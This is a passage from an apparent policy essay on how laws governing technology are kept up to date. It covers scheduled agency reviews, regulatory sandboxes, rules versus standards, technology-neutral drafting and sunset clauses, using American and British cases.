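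Agencies had understandable reasons to avoid built-in reviews. A rule that may soon change is hard to enforce, reversing a decision looks weak, and re-examining old rules uses money that officials need for new ones. More surprisingly, outsiders did not demand reviews, though both industry and campaigners regularly complain about existing rules. McCray and his colleagues speculate that firms value stability more than good rules, and that campaigners fear losing if a rule is contested again.

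### When review is worth its cost

Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University studied scheduled reviews for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure. *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (Bennear and Wiener 2021) argues that review is more useful where science, technology or society is changing quickly, because a fixed rule then fits worse each year. Review is less useful where it takes staff away from more important work, or where people have made plans that depend on the rule. Bennear and Wiener think the same considerations should determine how often agencies review a rule.

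Suppose, as a made-up example, that a rule fits perfectly just after each review, and that the yearly loss from its growing mismatch then rises by 1.6 units every year. Each review costs 20 units, including the disruption to firms. If officials review the rule every T years, the average yearly cost of reviews and mismatch together is 20/T + 0.8T. This cost is lowest at five years, when it is 8 units, and rises to 10 units at either ten years or two and a half. If the loss grew four times as fast, the best interval would be two and a half years. The calculation assumes that every review fixes the rule, but a review that leaves a bad rule in place costs 20 units and gains nothing.

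Legislators rarely explain the interval they choose. The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), a summary of the study, counts at least 20 statutes that set a fixed interval and at least 20 that only require review "periodically" or "from time to time". Agencies were more likely to carry out a review when the statute gave a number of years, probably in part because people can enforce a deadline in court.

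A review deadline alone does not keep rules up to date, though. Since 1980 the Regulatory Flexibility Act has required agencies to review, within ten years, any rule that significantly affects many small businesses. Four decades later, officials at OSHA, the workplace safety agency, told Bennear and Wiener that they were still working through a backlog of first reviews. Nobody the researchers interviewed named these reviews as an important source of better rules.

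### American air quality standards

McCray and his colleagues considered the air quality standards probably the most fully developed example of planned adaptation. The Clean Air Act makes the EPA limit the concentration of six common pollutants in outdoor air, at a level that protects health with an adequate margin of safety. In 1977 Congress added a duty to complete a "thorough review" of each limit by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. A review has five main steps:

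1. The EPA publishes a plan and calls for new research.
2. Its scientists assess the evidence on health.
3. Its staff estimate the risks at different limits and set out options.
4. An independent committee of scientists criticises the drafts and advises the head of the EPA.
5. The head of the EPA proposes to keep or change the limit, takes public comments and decides. The law does not allow the cost of meeting the limit to count.

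The EPA has seldom finished its reviews on time. Scott Pruitt, then its head, admitted in a memo that it had routinely taken twice as long as the law allows (Pruitt 2018). The agency set its first limit on ozone and related pollutants in 1971 (EPA 2024). It then reached decisions on ozone in 1979, 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015 and 2020, at intervals of roughly 14, four, 11, seven and five years. In its press release on the 2020 decision, the agency celebrated meeting the deadline for an ozone review for only the second time (EPA 2020). Whether it did depends on how the deadline is counted, because Pruitt's memo had put it in October and the decision came on 23 December.

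By April 2026 five of the six pollutants were overdue for review, as Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026) explains.

| Pollutant | Last five-yearly review | Last change to the main health limit |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | None since 1971 |
| Lead | 2016 | 2008 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2018 | 2010 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2019 | 2010 |
| Ozone | 2020 | 2015 |
| Fine particles | 2020 | 2024 |

An old limit is not necessarily out of date, since a review can find that it still protects people. Limits on particles are better evidence that reviews matter. The EPA at first limited the total weight of dust and smoke in the air. Studies then showed that smaller particles did more harm, so in 1987 the agency switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and in 1997 it added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress also paid for ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. The yearly limit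 for fine particles fell from 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. The government's very uncertain estimates attribute around two-thirds of the benefits of all federal regulation to particle controls.

Lawsuits led to many of these revisions. Anyone can sue the EPA for missing a deadline, and the court then sets a date but lets the agency choose the limit. The 1997 limit for fine particles followed a suit by the American Lung Association. The EPA left its 1978 limit for lead unchanged for 30 years, until another suit forced a review and the agency cut the limit by 90%. Court dates can also rush the agency. In 2006, the chair of the scientific committee complained that the EPA was always having to "hurry things along".

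This pressure works only while the people who sue expect to like the result. Jenner & Block noted that environmental groups had stopped suing over late reviews because they feared what the Trump administration would decide. In 2024 the Biden administration settled one such suit by promising a decision on nitrogen oxides by November 2028. In July 2026 the groups agreed to postpone it until 2029, after Trump leaves office. *Major EPA air rule kicked to Trump's successor* (Guillén, 2026) quotes one of their lawyers as saying it was better "to hope for a more favorable future administration".

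The EPA can also revise a limit between scheduled reviews, as it did for fine particles in 2024. The first Trump administration had kept the limit at 12 in 2020. Under President Biden, the EPA added newer studies to the existing science assessment and lowered the limit to 9. Industry groups and several states sued, and in November 2025 the EPA, again under Trump, asked the court to cancel the rule because the agency had not done a thorough review first. On 26 June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused and upheld the limit. The court reasoned that requiring a full review before every change would stop the EPA from responding promptly to new science (Vargas 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*).

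Industry groups have asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. They argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Cert. Petition Chamber v. EPA U.S. Supreme Court* that the act requires a thorough review before any revision. If the ruling stands, future administrations could also loosen limits more quickly, provided they can justify the change on health grounds. The new limit had made little practical difference by the time of the ruling. States don't have to plan how to meet it until the EPA lists the areas that fail it, and the agency had missed its deadline for that list too.

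### Copyright exemptions

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal to break a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress worried that locks would also block lawful uses, such as quoting a film in a lecture. It therefore told the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Copyright Office, to consider exemptions every three years.

People who want an exemption must show that a lock is preventing a lawful use, or probably will within the next three years. The Copyright Office collects evidence and replies, usually holds hearings, consults the Commerce Department and makes a recommendation to the Librarian. A round takes about 16 months. The exemptions last until the next round.

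The Librarian granted two exemptions in 2000 and ten in 2015. Exemptions granted after 2000 have let people unlock phones to change networks, copy film clips for teaching and criticism, look for security flaws, and repair cars and tractors that run on locked software. In 2024 the Librarian added commercial kitchen equipment, after repair advocates complained about McDonald's ice cream machines.

For most of the scheme's history, supporters of an exemption had to prove their case again at each review. An exemption for studying the secret lists of sites that internet filters block lapsed in 2006 because its supporters relied on old evidence. In 2010 the Copyright Office recommended dropping an exemption that helped blind people have e-books read aloud, citing a lack of evidence, but the Librarian kept it. In 2012 the Librarian stopped exempting newly bought phones from the ban on unlocking.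 More than 100,000 people signed a petition against the change, and Congress restored the exemption by statute in 2014, but only until the next review.

Since 2018, the Copyright Office has renewed exemptions based on a short declaration, unless someone raises a serious objection. Anyone who wants a new or broader exemption still has to go through the full process.

The exemptions let people break a digital lock, but the act separately bans selling tools to do so, and the Librarian cannot lift that ban. A farmer can therefore legally break the lock on his own tractor, but a company that sells him the software to do it may be breaking the law. The reviews have added exemptions for phones, tractors and ice cream machines, but the 1998 ban on selling tools remains.

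The Librarian of Congress's review of copyright exemptions has been much more punctual than the EPA's air quality reviews. Of nine rounds between 2000 and 2024, only one ended more than about a month late. If the Librarian does nothing, the exemptions expire and their users complain at once. When the EPA misses a date, the old limit stays in force, and those who like it have no reason to object.

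### The British sandbox

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, opened its sandbox in 2016. A test works as follows:

1. A firm applies, and must show that its product is new, could benefit consumers, and is ready for a test that it could not easily run otherwise.
2. An FCA case officer agrees a plan with the firm, covering the number of customers, the length of the test (usually up to six months), the safeguards and a way to wind it down.
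3. An unlicensed firm gets a restricted licence that covers only the test. A licensed firm can get guidance or a waiver of one of the FCA's own rules, but the FCA cannot waive an act of Parliament.
4. The firm sells the product to real customers and reports to the case officer.
5. The firm writes a final report and decides whether to seek a full licence.

The safeguards depended on the risk. Firms testing automated financial advice had human advisers check it, and firms sending money abroad in digital currency had to promise to refund any money that went missing. In the first two rounds, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 went on to run tests. Firms have been able to apply at any time since 2021.

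The idea spread quickly. The World Bank counted 73 financial sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions by late 2020.

General rules that changed because of a British test are much harder to find. The FCA reported in 2017 that about 90% of the firms that finished the first round went on towards a wider launch, but that figure doesn't measure changes to rules. The FCA has published little that would let an outsider trace a rule change to a particular test. Most tests took place under a restricted licence, so the sandbox mainly helped new firms fit existing rules.

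Sandboxes elsewhere have led to new law. In Japan, the company Luup tested electric scooters on university campuses in 2019 under a national sandbox, then on public roads under a related scheme. Parliament amended the traffic law in 2022 to create a category for the scooters. South Korea's government reported in early 2022 that it had approved 632 trials in three years and had changed the underlying rules in 129 cases, or about a fifth. Korean law can also extend a temporary permit while a ministry amends the relevant rule, so a successful firm does not have to stop operating in the meantime.

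Since March 2023 the EU has run a trial that lets some firms trade and settle shares and bonds on a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger that cryptocurrencies use, with exemptions from the usual rules. In June 2025 the securities regulator ESMA reported that only three firms had authorisation. Firms blamed low limits on the value they could handle and doubts about how long the permissions would last. The Commission proposed much higher limits that December. The built-in review prompted this proposal, but two years of the trial had produced little experience to base it on.

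Some economists favour letting trials grow in stages. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator who does not know how quickly firms learn about a technology's risks, whether through use or the passage of time. In the model, the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast the technology may grow and adjusting the cap over time. The FCA's limits on customer numbers are a rough version of this, but they apply only to firms that volunteer.

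### Cost, evidence and stability

Review takes a lot of work. When Pruitt insisted on the five-year deadline, EPA staff had to review ozone and particles at the same time. "It's just a lot for EPA to do," a former senior air official told Reilly (2020), in *Pruitt goal for reg reviews a bridge too far for EPA*. Pruitt's successor stopped using outside expert panels for the reviews, saying this would save time, so the agency became more punctual partly because it took less outside advice. Continuous work may be a better solution. EPA staff told Bennear and Wiener that the five-year cycle became more manageable once the same people followed the science continuously instead of starting over for each review.

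Critics are mostly right that regulators rarely collect the data needed for reviews. An American agency needs White House approval to demand information from many firms, and a reporting duty counts as a cost of the new rule, so officials have a reason to leave it out. Air quality rules avoid this problem because researchers can study pollution and illness without the polluters' help. The copyright scheme makes petitioners supply the evidence, which favours organised groups. Sandbox firms supply their own evidence from small tests that last a few months and would probably miss a loan that goes bad in its third year.

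Regulators can sometimes spot outdated rules using information they already have. FAA staff told Bennear and Wiener that many requests for the same waiver are a sign that a rule is out of date. Drone operators sent the agency many such requests, but knowing that a rule is outdated does not ensure a quick replacement.

The objection that changing rules make investment harder is strongest for factories and power stations, which last for decades. Between 2020 and 2025 the EPA kept its limit on fine particles, cut it by a quarter and then tried to reverse the cut. But those reversals followed elections, and a firm can plan for a scheduled review more easily than for a change of president. Bennear and Wiener add that the prospect of review may help opponents accept a rule, though it may also tempt firms to delay complying in the hope that the rule will be relaxed.

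### What went with real revision

In the five successes that McCray and his colleagues found, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the rule. Outsiders had usually imposed this arrangement on the agency. These features don't guarantee that rules will be updated. Congress also imposed the ten-year reviews, and OSHA assigns them to a different office from the one that analysed the original rule, but they have mostly led OSHA to change its guidance and enforcement policies rather than its rules.

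| | Air quality standards | Copyright exemptions | British sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | A date in the statute, often followed by a lawsuit | A date in the statute | No review of general rules is required |
| If officials do nothing | The old limit stays | The exemptions expire | The general rules stay |
| Who supplies the evidence | Mostly public research | People who want an exemption | The firm running the test |
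| What officials can change | The limit itself | Exemptions, but not the ban | Mainly one firm's conditions |

Revision was most substantial for air quality, where officials had research money and could change the rule itself, and where outsiders could force a decision. It was most regular for copyright, where inaction had immediate negative consequences. The British sandbox came with neither the power to change a statute nor any duty to reconsider the general rules after a test.

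Parliament has since tried to fix this for one part of finance. A 2023 act lets the Treasury suspend parts of financial law for a trial and, after reporting to Parliament, make the changes permanent. The first trial, which covers trading and settlement of digital securities, opened in 2024 and can run until January 2029.

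## Do broad principles outlast detailed rules?

A law written in broad terms may not need scheduled reviews. The *Howey* test, which the Supreme Court wrote in a case about orange groves, covered crypto tokens 70 years later. Supporters of broad standards, such as "act reasonably", hope others will last as well, because judges and regulators can apply old words to new facts. Lawmakers have to amend a detailed rule, such as a numerical speed limit, when the facts change. But a broad standard can last for decades and still give people poor guidance.

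### What each kind of law costs

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, made the best-known economic comparison of rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). In his definition, lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard would ban the release of "hazardous" substances, and a court would decide after a spill whether the spilled substance was hazardous.

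A detailed rule costs more to write than a broad principle because somebody has to study the substances first, but it saves money every time a firm or a judge can check the list. Rules are therefore the better choice when many people face the same question. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of dry cleaners, who all dispose of similar fluids and would otherwise each have to find out what is safe. A rule about a chemical that hardly anyone uses might never repay the cost of writing it.

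Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs $1 million to write and a standard costs $100,000. Each business decision costs $100 under the rule, for looking it up, and $1,000 under the standard, for legal advice and the occasional lawsuit. The rule costs $900,000 more to write but saves $900 per decision, so it becomes cheaper overall after 1,000 decisions.

| Decisions a year | Years before the law is out of date | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
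|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | $1.5 million | $5.1 million |
| 50 | 10 | $1.05 million | $0.6 million |
| 500 | 1 | $1.05 million | $0.6 million |

The variety of decisions matters as much as their frequency. If the 500 yearly decisions concerned ten different products, each needing its own rule, the ten rules would have to last 22 years to cost less than one standard.

The last row of the table shows the case for broad standards in fast-moving fields, where a rule may be out of date before enough people have used it to justify the cost of writing it. But Kaplow points out that change makes standards more expensive too, because old rulings become a poorer guide to what a court will decide next. If that raised the cost of each decision under the standard from $1,000 to $1,900, a rule that lasted only a year would cost no more than the standard. Lawmakers can also revise rules, and Kaplow observes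 that detailed tax law hardly changes more slowly than the law of negligence. Legislatures revisit taxes all the time, though, and the American rules on engineered crops show how long a revision can take in other fields.

Standards also tend to turn into rules. Once a court has decided that a substance is hazardous, everyone else knows to treat it that way. Kaplow doubts that waiting for such a ruling is usually wise. People have to guess until the court decides, and the court has evidence from only one case, whereas a government could commission a study at the start.

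### Montana's speed limit

Having to guess what a rule requires is a more serious problem when a wrong guess is an offence. After the national speed limit ended in December 1995, Montana returned to an older law that set no numerical daytime limit for cars. Road signs gave the daytime limit as "reasonable and prudent".

In March 1996 a police officer stopped Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles an hour on a two-lane highway. The officer thought this was too fast for the road but gave no opinion on what speed would have been lawful. In December 1998 Montana's Supreme Court threw out the conviction in *State v. Stanko*. It held that the law was too vague to give drivers fair notice and let individual officers decide what the limit was. The legislature set a limit of 75 on interstate highways the following spring.

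Technology did not cause this failure. Driving is among the most frequent and uniform human activities, so Kaplow's comparison favours a numerical limit. Courts still ask whether a driver took reasonable care when an injured person sues for damages, but a vague duty is easier to defend in those lawsuits than as the basis for a criminal conviction.

### Technology-neutral law

Legislators often seek a middle way by writing technology-neutral law, which does not mention or favour any particular technology. Bennett Moses finds two aims behind the phrase. One is to treat competing technologies alike, which drafters can often do for technologies that already exist. The other is to keep the law working as technology changes, which requires drafters to predict those changes. For example, a legislator in 1800 had no reason to define "mother", because no woman could yet carry another woman's genetic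 child.

Drafters can make a law last longer by stating its purpose more generally. They could widen Bennett Moses's imaginary rule about car brakes from stopping distances to collisions, and eventually to a duty to "act so as to preserve human life". That duty would never go out of date, but it is too vague for a car manufacturer to design anything from it. Bennett Moses thinks very general rules do work for some subjects, such as limits on market power. For the rest, she recommends the most general wording that still tells people what to do, with definitions that explain the idea behind words such as "document".

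She concludes that wording can reduce the problem but not remove it, and that a legal system also needs institutions that keep adjusting the law. Agencies can fill in and update the details. Judges can read a law in light of its purpose, as British judges eventually did with the definition of an embryo. Law reform bodies can look for gaps. The role of agencies has weakened in the United States since she wrote in 2007, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

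### The Copyright Act of 1976

The US Copyright Act of 1976 is a good test of neutral drafting, because Congress wanted it to cover inventions that nobody had thought of yet. It protects original works in "any tangible medium of expression, now known or later developed". Congress has never changed those words, which cover e-books and music files without difficulty.

The rest of the act has changed often. The U.S. Copyright Office lists 80 later enactments up to December 2025, or about one every seven months. That total overstates the problem, since the list includes the Digital Millennium Copyright Act five times and many changes to fees and procedure. But 11 entries concern satellite television, for which Congress had written a narrow special licence that needed repeated attention even as the broad definition lasted.

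David Nimmer, co-author of a leading copyright treatise, draws a similar lesson in *The Copyright Act Never Goes Out of Fashion* (Nimmer 2026). In the 1970s, patent, copyright and trade secret law each fitted computer programs imperfectly. A national commission could have proposed a new kind of right for programs, but it recommended ordinary copyright, and Congress agreed in 1980. Judges have since worked out the details, most prominently in a 2021 Supreme Court ruling that let Google reuse some of the code behind the Java programming language.

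Congress wrote detailed rules for computer chips in 1984, in 14 sections with a separate term of protection, notice and rules on studying a rival's design. Nimmer counts two reported disputes under them in more than 40 years. The Audio Home Recording Act, on digital tape, has also produced two, one over a portable music player and one over car systems that stored music on a hard drive. In both, the courts held that the act did not apply. Because Congress had exempted computers, the act also did not cover later copying over the internet.

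The number of lawsuits is a rough measure, because a rule that everyone understands and obeys may produce none. Chip makers may also have stopped copying one another's layouts because chips became too complicated to copy. The tape act is the clearer failure, since people went on copying music.

Brad Greenberg is less impressed by the act's broad wording. In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, he argues that neutral drafting is often self-defeating. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, sets out his four objections:

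- Congress cannot predict what it will cost to apply copyright to a technology that does not exist yet.
- Broad terms have unclear edges, and Congress neglects them because it believes that a neutral law needs no updating.
- Results depend on how a judge looks at a technology. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all helped people download music without paying, but courts found them liable on different grounds.
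- Extending old rights to new businesses may favour the businesses that grew up with those rights.

The case of the American company Aereo supports several of these points. Aereo rented each subscriber a tiny antenna and streamed them the broadcasts it received. Viewers may lawfully use an antenna at home, and Aereo said it was only supplying the equipment. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the service infringed copyright because it resembled cable television too closely. Aereo then applied for the licence that lets cable companies carry broadcasts. Patel writes that the Copyright Office refused and that Aereo then filed for bankruptcy. Aereo resembled a cable company closely enough to be liable under the broad part of the act, but not closely enough to qualify for a licence under the narrow part.

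Greenberg would have Congress write copyright law for known technologies and let agencies and courts decide whether a new technology is equivalent to one of them. A technology outside the listed categories would usually pay a fee set by an agency, and copyright owners could not shut it down. Linford replies that this would create more unclear boundaries between categories, because a court would have to compare each new device with several of them. He also defends Congress's decision to treat old and new technology alike, which he considers a deliberate policy. He likes the fee, but suggests that judges award it instead of ordering a service to stop. A fee would have suited Aereo, whose subscribers were already paying for the service.

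### A computer crime law that spread

In October 1986 Congress passed two laws on computers. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act contained a 180-day cutoff that stopped making sense once storage became cheap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who obtains information by using a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding "authorized access", and that wording came to cover more and more people.

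The act at first mainly protected government and bank computers. In 1996 Congress extended it to any computer used in interstate commerce, which soon meant any computer on the internet. By then employers were giving staff computers with policies on how to use them, and some courts held that an employee who broke such a policy had exceeded authorised access. A workplace dispute could therefore become a federal crime. In 2008 a jury convicted Lori Drew under the act after she helped create a false MySpace profile, which the site's terms prohibited. The profile was used to torment a 13-year-old girl, who killed herself. The judge overturned the verdict because the act would be too vague if it made every breach of a website's terms a crime. The Montana court had found the same fault in the speed limit.

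The Supreme Court first interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database, which his department's policy allowed him to use only for police work. The Court ruled six to three that he had not violated the act. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by opening files that are off limits to them, not by misusing files they may open. The majority wrote that on the government's reading, "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens are criminals". The dissenters objected that present-day habits are no guide to what Congress meant in the 1980s.

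*Law Proofing the Future* presents the act as a warning against writing statutes for new technology, but the act's history is more mixed. Congress widened it in 1996, so changing habits explain only part of its spread. The open wording also let the Court narrow the act without waiting for Congress, which has not managed to repeal the 180-day cutoff. But for 25 years, people did not know whether breaking an office policy was a crime. The Court also left open whether a written policy can put a file off limits, or whether only a barrier such as a password can.

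### Britain's principles for banks

Under principles-based regulation, a regulator sets general duties for a whole industry and leaves firms and supervisors to work out how to meet them. The best-known trial was in Britain, where the Financial Services Authority (FSA) took over the regulation of nearly all finance in 2001. The FSA had 11 principles, including that a firm must treat its customers fairly and maintain adequate financial resources. It also had a very long book of detailed rules, and from about 2005 it tried to shorten the book and rely more on the principles. For example, it replaced its detailed instructions on preventing money laundering with a few general requirements.

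In September 2007 depositors queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that had depended on short-term borrowing. The government took it over five months later, and in 2008 it also had to rescue much larger banks. In March 2009 Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA promised more intrusive supervision, and that autumn it adopted detailed rules on how much cash and easily sold assets a bank must hold. In 2013 Parliament replaced the FSA with two bodies. One was responsible for the safety of banks and insurers, and the other, the FCA, which later opened the sandbox, was responsible for how firms treat customers.

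Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, analysed principles-based regulation in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black 2008) and *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black 2010). The earlier paper describes several ways the approach can defeat itself. Firms will ignore principles that aren't enforced. But if the regulator punishes firms for honest misjudgements, they will ask for detailed guidance, treat it as rules, and lose the flexibility that principles were meant to provide. The approach also depends on trust between firms and the regulator, even though it is supposed to create that trust.

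Others blame the supervisors rather than the principles. Ford, in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, argues that the crisis showed the danger of principles without "an effective regulatory presence", and that rushing to write more rules would be the wrong response. Northern Rock's history mostly supports this. The FSA's own auditors found that its supervisors had met the bank's managers much less often than those of similar banks. The bank's capital was also subject to elaborate international rules, under which the FSA approved Northern Rock's own risk models in June 2007. The approval reduced the capital the bank had to hold, and the bank then raised its dividend. The United States, which relied more on detailed rules, had a banking crisis too. Still, a regulator that gives up detailed rules has to rely on good supervisors, so weak supervision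 is a risk of the principles-based approach and only partly excuses its failures.

The FCA kept its 11 principles and in 2023 added a twelfth, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. The original principles also covered conduct that the detailed rules had missed. British banks had sold millions of people insurance on their loans that many did not need or could not claim on. When customers complained, the banks argued that they owed nothing extra under the principles if they had followed the detailed selling rules. The High Court rejected this argument in 2011, and firms ended up paying more than £38 billion in compensation, but the sales had already gone on for years.

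### Principles for new technology

Marchant's 2011 book on the gap between technology and law includes a chapter he wrote with Ruth Carter, *Principles-Based Regulation and Emerging Technology*. They argue that detailed rules quickly become obsolete in industries where innovation is common, and that broad principles would help the US government keep up and give companies more freedom in designing products. They acknowledge that the approach has drawbacks.

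Since 1938 US federal law has banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission, which found it hard to write its own rules, used that ban against companies that protected customers' data badly. Thieves broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole card details from more than 600,000 customers. Wyndham said that nobody had told it what security the law required, but in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the company had fair notice, partly because it had been hacked before.

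Three years later another appeals court threw out the commission's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory whose patient records had leaked through a file-sharing program. The order required "reasonable" security, which the court held was too indefinite to enforce. The 1938 wording covered a kind of harm that Congress could not have foreseen when it adopted the wording, but the commission needed something closer to a rule to tell a particular company what to do.

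### Which texts last longer

The lifespans of written constitutions offer a rough check on the idea that broad wording endures. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that the typical national constitution since 1789 lasted 19 years, and that detailed constitutions tended to outlive vague ones. Constitutions that were easier to amend also lasted longer, up to a point. Donald Lutz found in 1994 that longer constitutions get more amendments.

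A constitution is a bargain over power, so these results may not carry over to laws on drones or software. But they fit the Copyright Act, which is long and detailed in most places and has stayed in force for half a century while Congress repeatedly amended it.

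## Do sunset clauses make lawmakers update the law?

Most statutes stay in force until a legislature repeals them, so an outdated law can survive because nobody acts. Under a sunset clause, a whole statute expires unless lawmakers renew it, much as copyright exemptions expire unless they are renewed in the three-yearly reviews.

### What expiry changes

Congress often uses sunset clauses. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, notes that much of its work consists of renewing laws that would otherwise expire. He argues that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks because lawmakers, who know little at first, can act for a limited time and decide again once they know more.

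The hypothetical technology used earlier to illustrate the value of waiting shows when this works. It has an even chance of doing 50 units of damage a year for four years, and the first year reveals whether it is harmful. Suppose now that the rule costs 20 units for each year it is in force, instead of 80 units at the start.

| Choice | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Pass a permanent law at once | 20 |
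| Wait a year, then decide | 45 |
| Pass a one-year law, then decide | 50 |

The one-year law is best because it prevents damage while lawmakers learn. But if they renew it out of habit, it is worth 20, the same as a permanent law. If they deadlock and it expires regardless of the evidence, it is worth 5. The one-year law also loses its advantage over waiting if the whole cost comes at the start, for example because factories must install equipment.

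In *The Innovation State*, the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás (2015) recommends sunset clauses for fast-changing technologies, because their rules easily become obsolete. She also proposes sunrise clauses, which delay a rule's start, and experimental regulations, which apply for a trial period. She argues that when regulators doubt which rules are best, they should experiment in favour of innovation, unless the doubt concerns health or safety.

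Critics doubt that lawmakers use the renewal decision as intended. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, argues that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process. Renewal also gives lobbyists another chance to bargain. Firms cannot plan past the expiry date, and a law that everyone wants can lapse because of an unrelated dispute.

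Lawmakers may also knowingly renew a bad law. Oh (2015) argues in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* that renewal depends on the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary one ended, and on whether certain key legislators could accept it. If letting a flawed hacking law expire would leave no law in its place, they may well renew it. On this account, expiry guarantees a vote on whether to keep a law, but not on how to improve it.

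### State agencies

Most of the evidence on sunset clauses concerns American state agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, under which regulatory agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. Typically, auditors or legislative staff evaluate the agency, a committee holds hearings, and the legislature then votes to keep, change or end it.

Sunset laws spread fast. In *The Status of Sunset in the States*, a report for the citizens' group Common Cause, Stephens (1982) counted 35 states with such laws and nearly 1,500 agencies reviewed. The states had ended almost one in five of those agencies and modified one in three. Common Cause had campaigned for sunset laws, but Stephens also described their problems. Alabama's House once voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours. Mississippi scheduled 16 agencies for review in 1980 and found that only one was still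 functioning, so some of the closures only removed defunct agencies from the statute book.

The states ended 271 bodies in the first six years but only about 54 more by January 1989. For later years, Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected 505 reviews from 11 states, of which 104 (21%) led to the end of a board or law. Ohio accounted for 79 of these because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share was about 11%. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended none.

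Changes were more common than abolition. In a small, unscientific sample of 15 reports, Baugus and Bose found that seven led to renewal with significant changes or recommendations, five to renewal without them, and two to abolition, while one decision was deferred. Texas, which has a permanent commission with its own staff, reviewed 13 bodies in 2024 and 2025. The legislature adopted many of the recommendations, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026).

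The number of states that abandoned sunset reviews depends on how abandonment is defined. In a 2001 survey reported in the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006), 32 of the 45 states that replied had adopted a sunset process, and 16 of those had dropped it. Baugus and Bose list only five repeals, but they count states with irregular or inactive programmes separately. South Carolina dropped its reviews in 1998 after finding that they cost far more than they saved.

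The best statistical evidence favours strict sunset laws. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, by Quandt, summarises a study he wrote with a colleague using state data from 1963 to 2022. They found the most consistent gains where whole agencies faced expiry, though the gains varied a good deal between states. They concluded that an expiry date becomes symbolic unless the threat of expiry is credible and lawmakers must actively choose to renew. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, a policy group. An earlier comparison, which Baugus and Bose describe, found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

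### Three technology laws

Licensing boards change slowly, so reviewing them is an easy test of sunset clauses. Congress also put expiry dates on three laws about technologies that changed a great deal while the laws were in force.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred new taxes on internet access for three years. Congress appointed a commission to study the subject, but its members could not reach the two-thirds majority needed for formal recommendations. The ban lapsed for about five weeks in 2001, and Congress then extended it for two years without revising it. It lapsed again in November 2003, this time for 13 months.

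By then many households had broadband. The 1998 definition of internet access left out telecommunications services, so some states taxed broadband over telephone lines but not the same service over cable. The 2004 renewal largely ended this difference and ordered GAO to study the ban. GAO reported in 2006 that states could still tax the network capacity that access providers bought from other companies, and the 2007 renewal extended the ban to those taxes. When the ban was next due to expire, in 2014, Congress passed a series of short extensions that changed only the expiration date. It made the ban permanent in 2016 and gave the few states that still taxed access until 2020 to stop.

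The satellite television licence dates from 1988, when many rural homes could not receive the national networks with an aerial. It let satellite companies send those homes the broadcasts of distant stations for a fee, without asking the copyright owners. Congress set it to expire after six years and then renewed it five times, with revisions each time:

- In 1994 it told arbitrators to base the fees on market value.
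- In 1999 it cut the fees that the arbitrators had raised. It also added a separate, permanent licence for local stations, which newer satellites had room to carry.
- In 2004 it extended the licence to digital broadcasts.
- In 2010 it rewrote the definition of a home without reception, because stations had switched off their analogue signals the year before.
- In 2014 it mostly changed neighbouring rules, including one on cable boxes.

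The 2010 renewal came five months late. Congress passed four short extensions in the meantime, but the licence still lapsed for two days in March, when Senator Jim Bunning held up a larger bill because of its cost. In December 2019, after the Copyright Office had reported a steep fall in the licence's use, Congress removed the expiry date but kept the licence only for recreational vehicles, commercial trucks and areas that lacked a network's local station. This is the best example of a sunset clause working as intended, since Congress adjusted the law to new technology and eventually ended most of the licence, although the broad version lasted 31 years instead of the six Congress had originally set.

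The Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988 responded to fears about plastic pistols. It banned any gun that was harder for a metal detector to pick up than a test object containing 3.7 ounces of steel. In May 2013 a Texan group published designs for a pistol that almost anyone could make on a 3D printer. The designs included a steel block so that the gun would comply, but the gun did not need the block to fire, so an owner could leave it out. Some senators wanted to require metal parts that a gun could not fire without. Others refused, and on 9 December, the day the act was due to expire, Congress renewed it for ten years without revising it.

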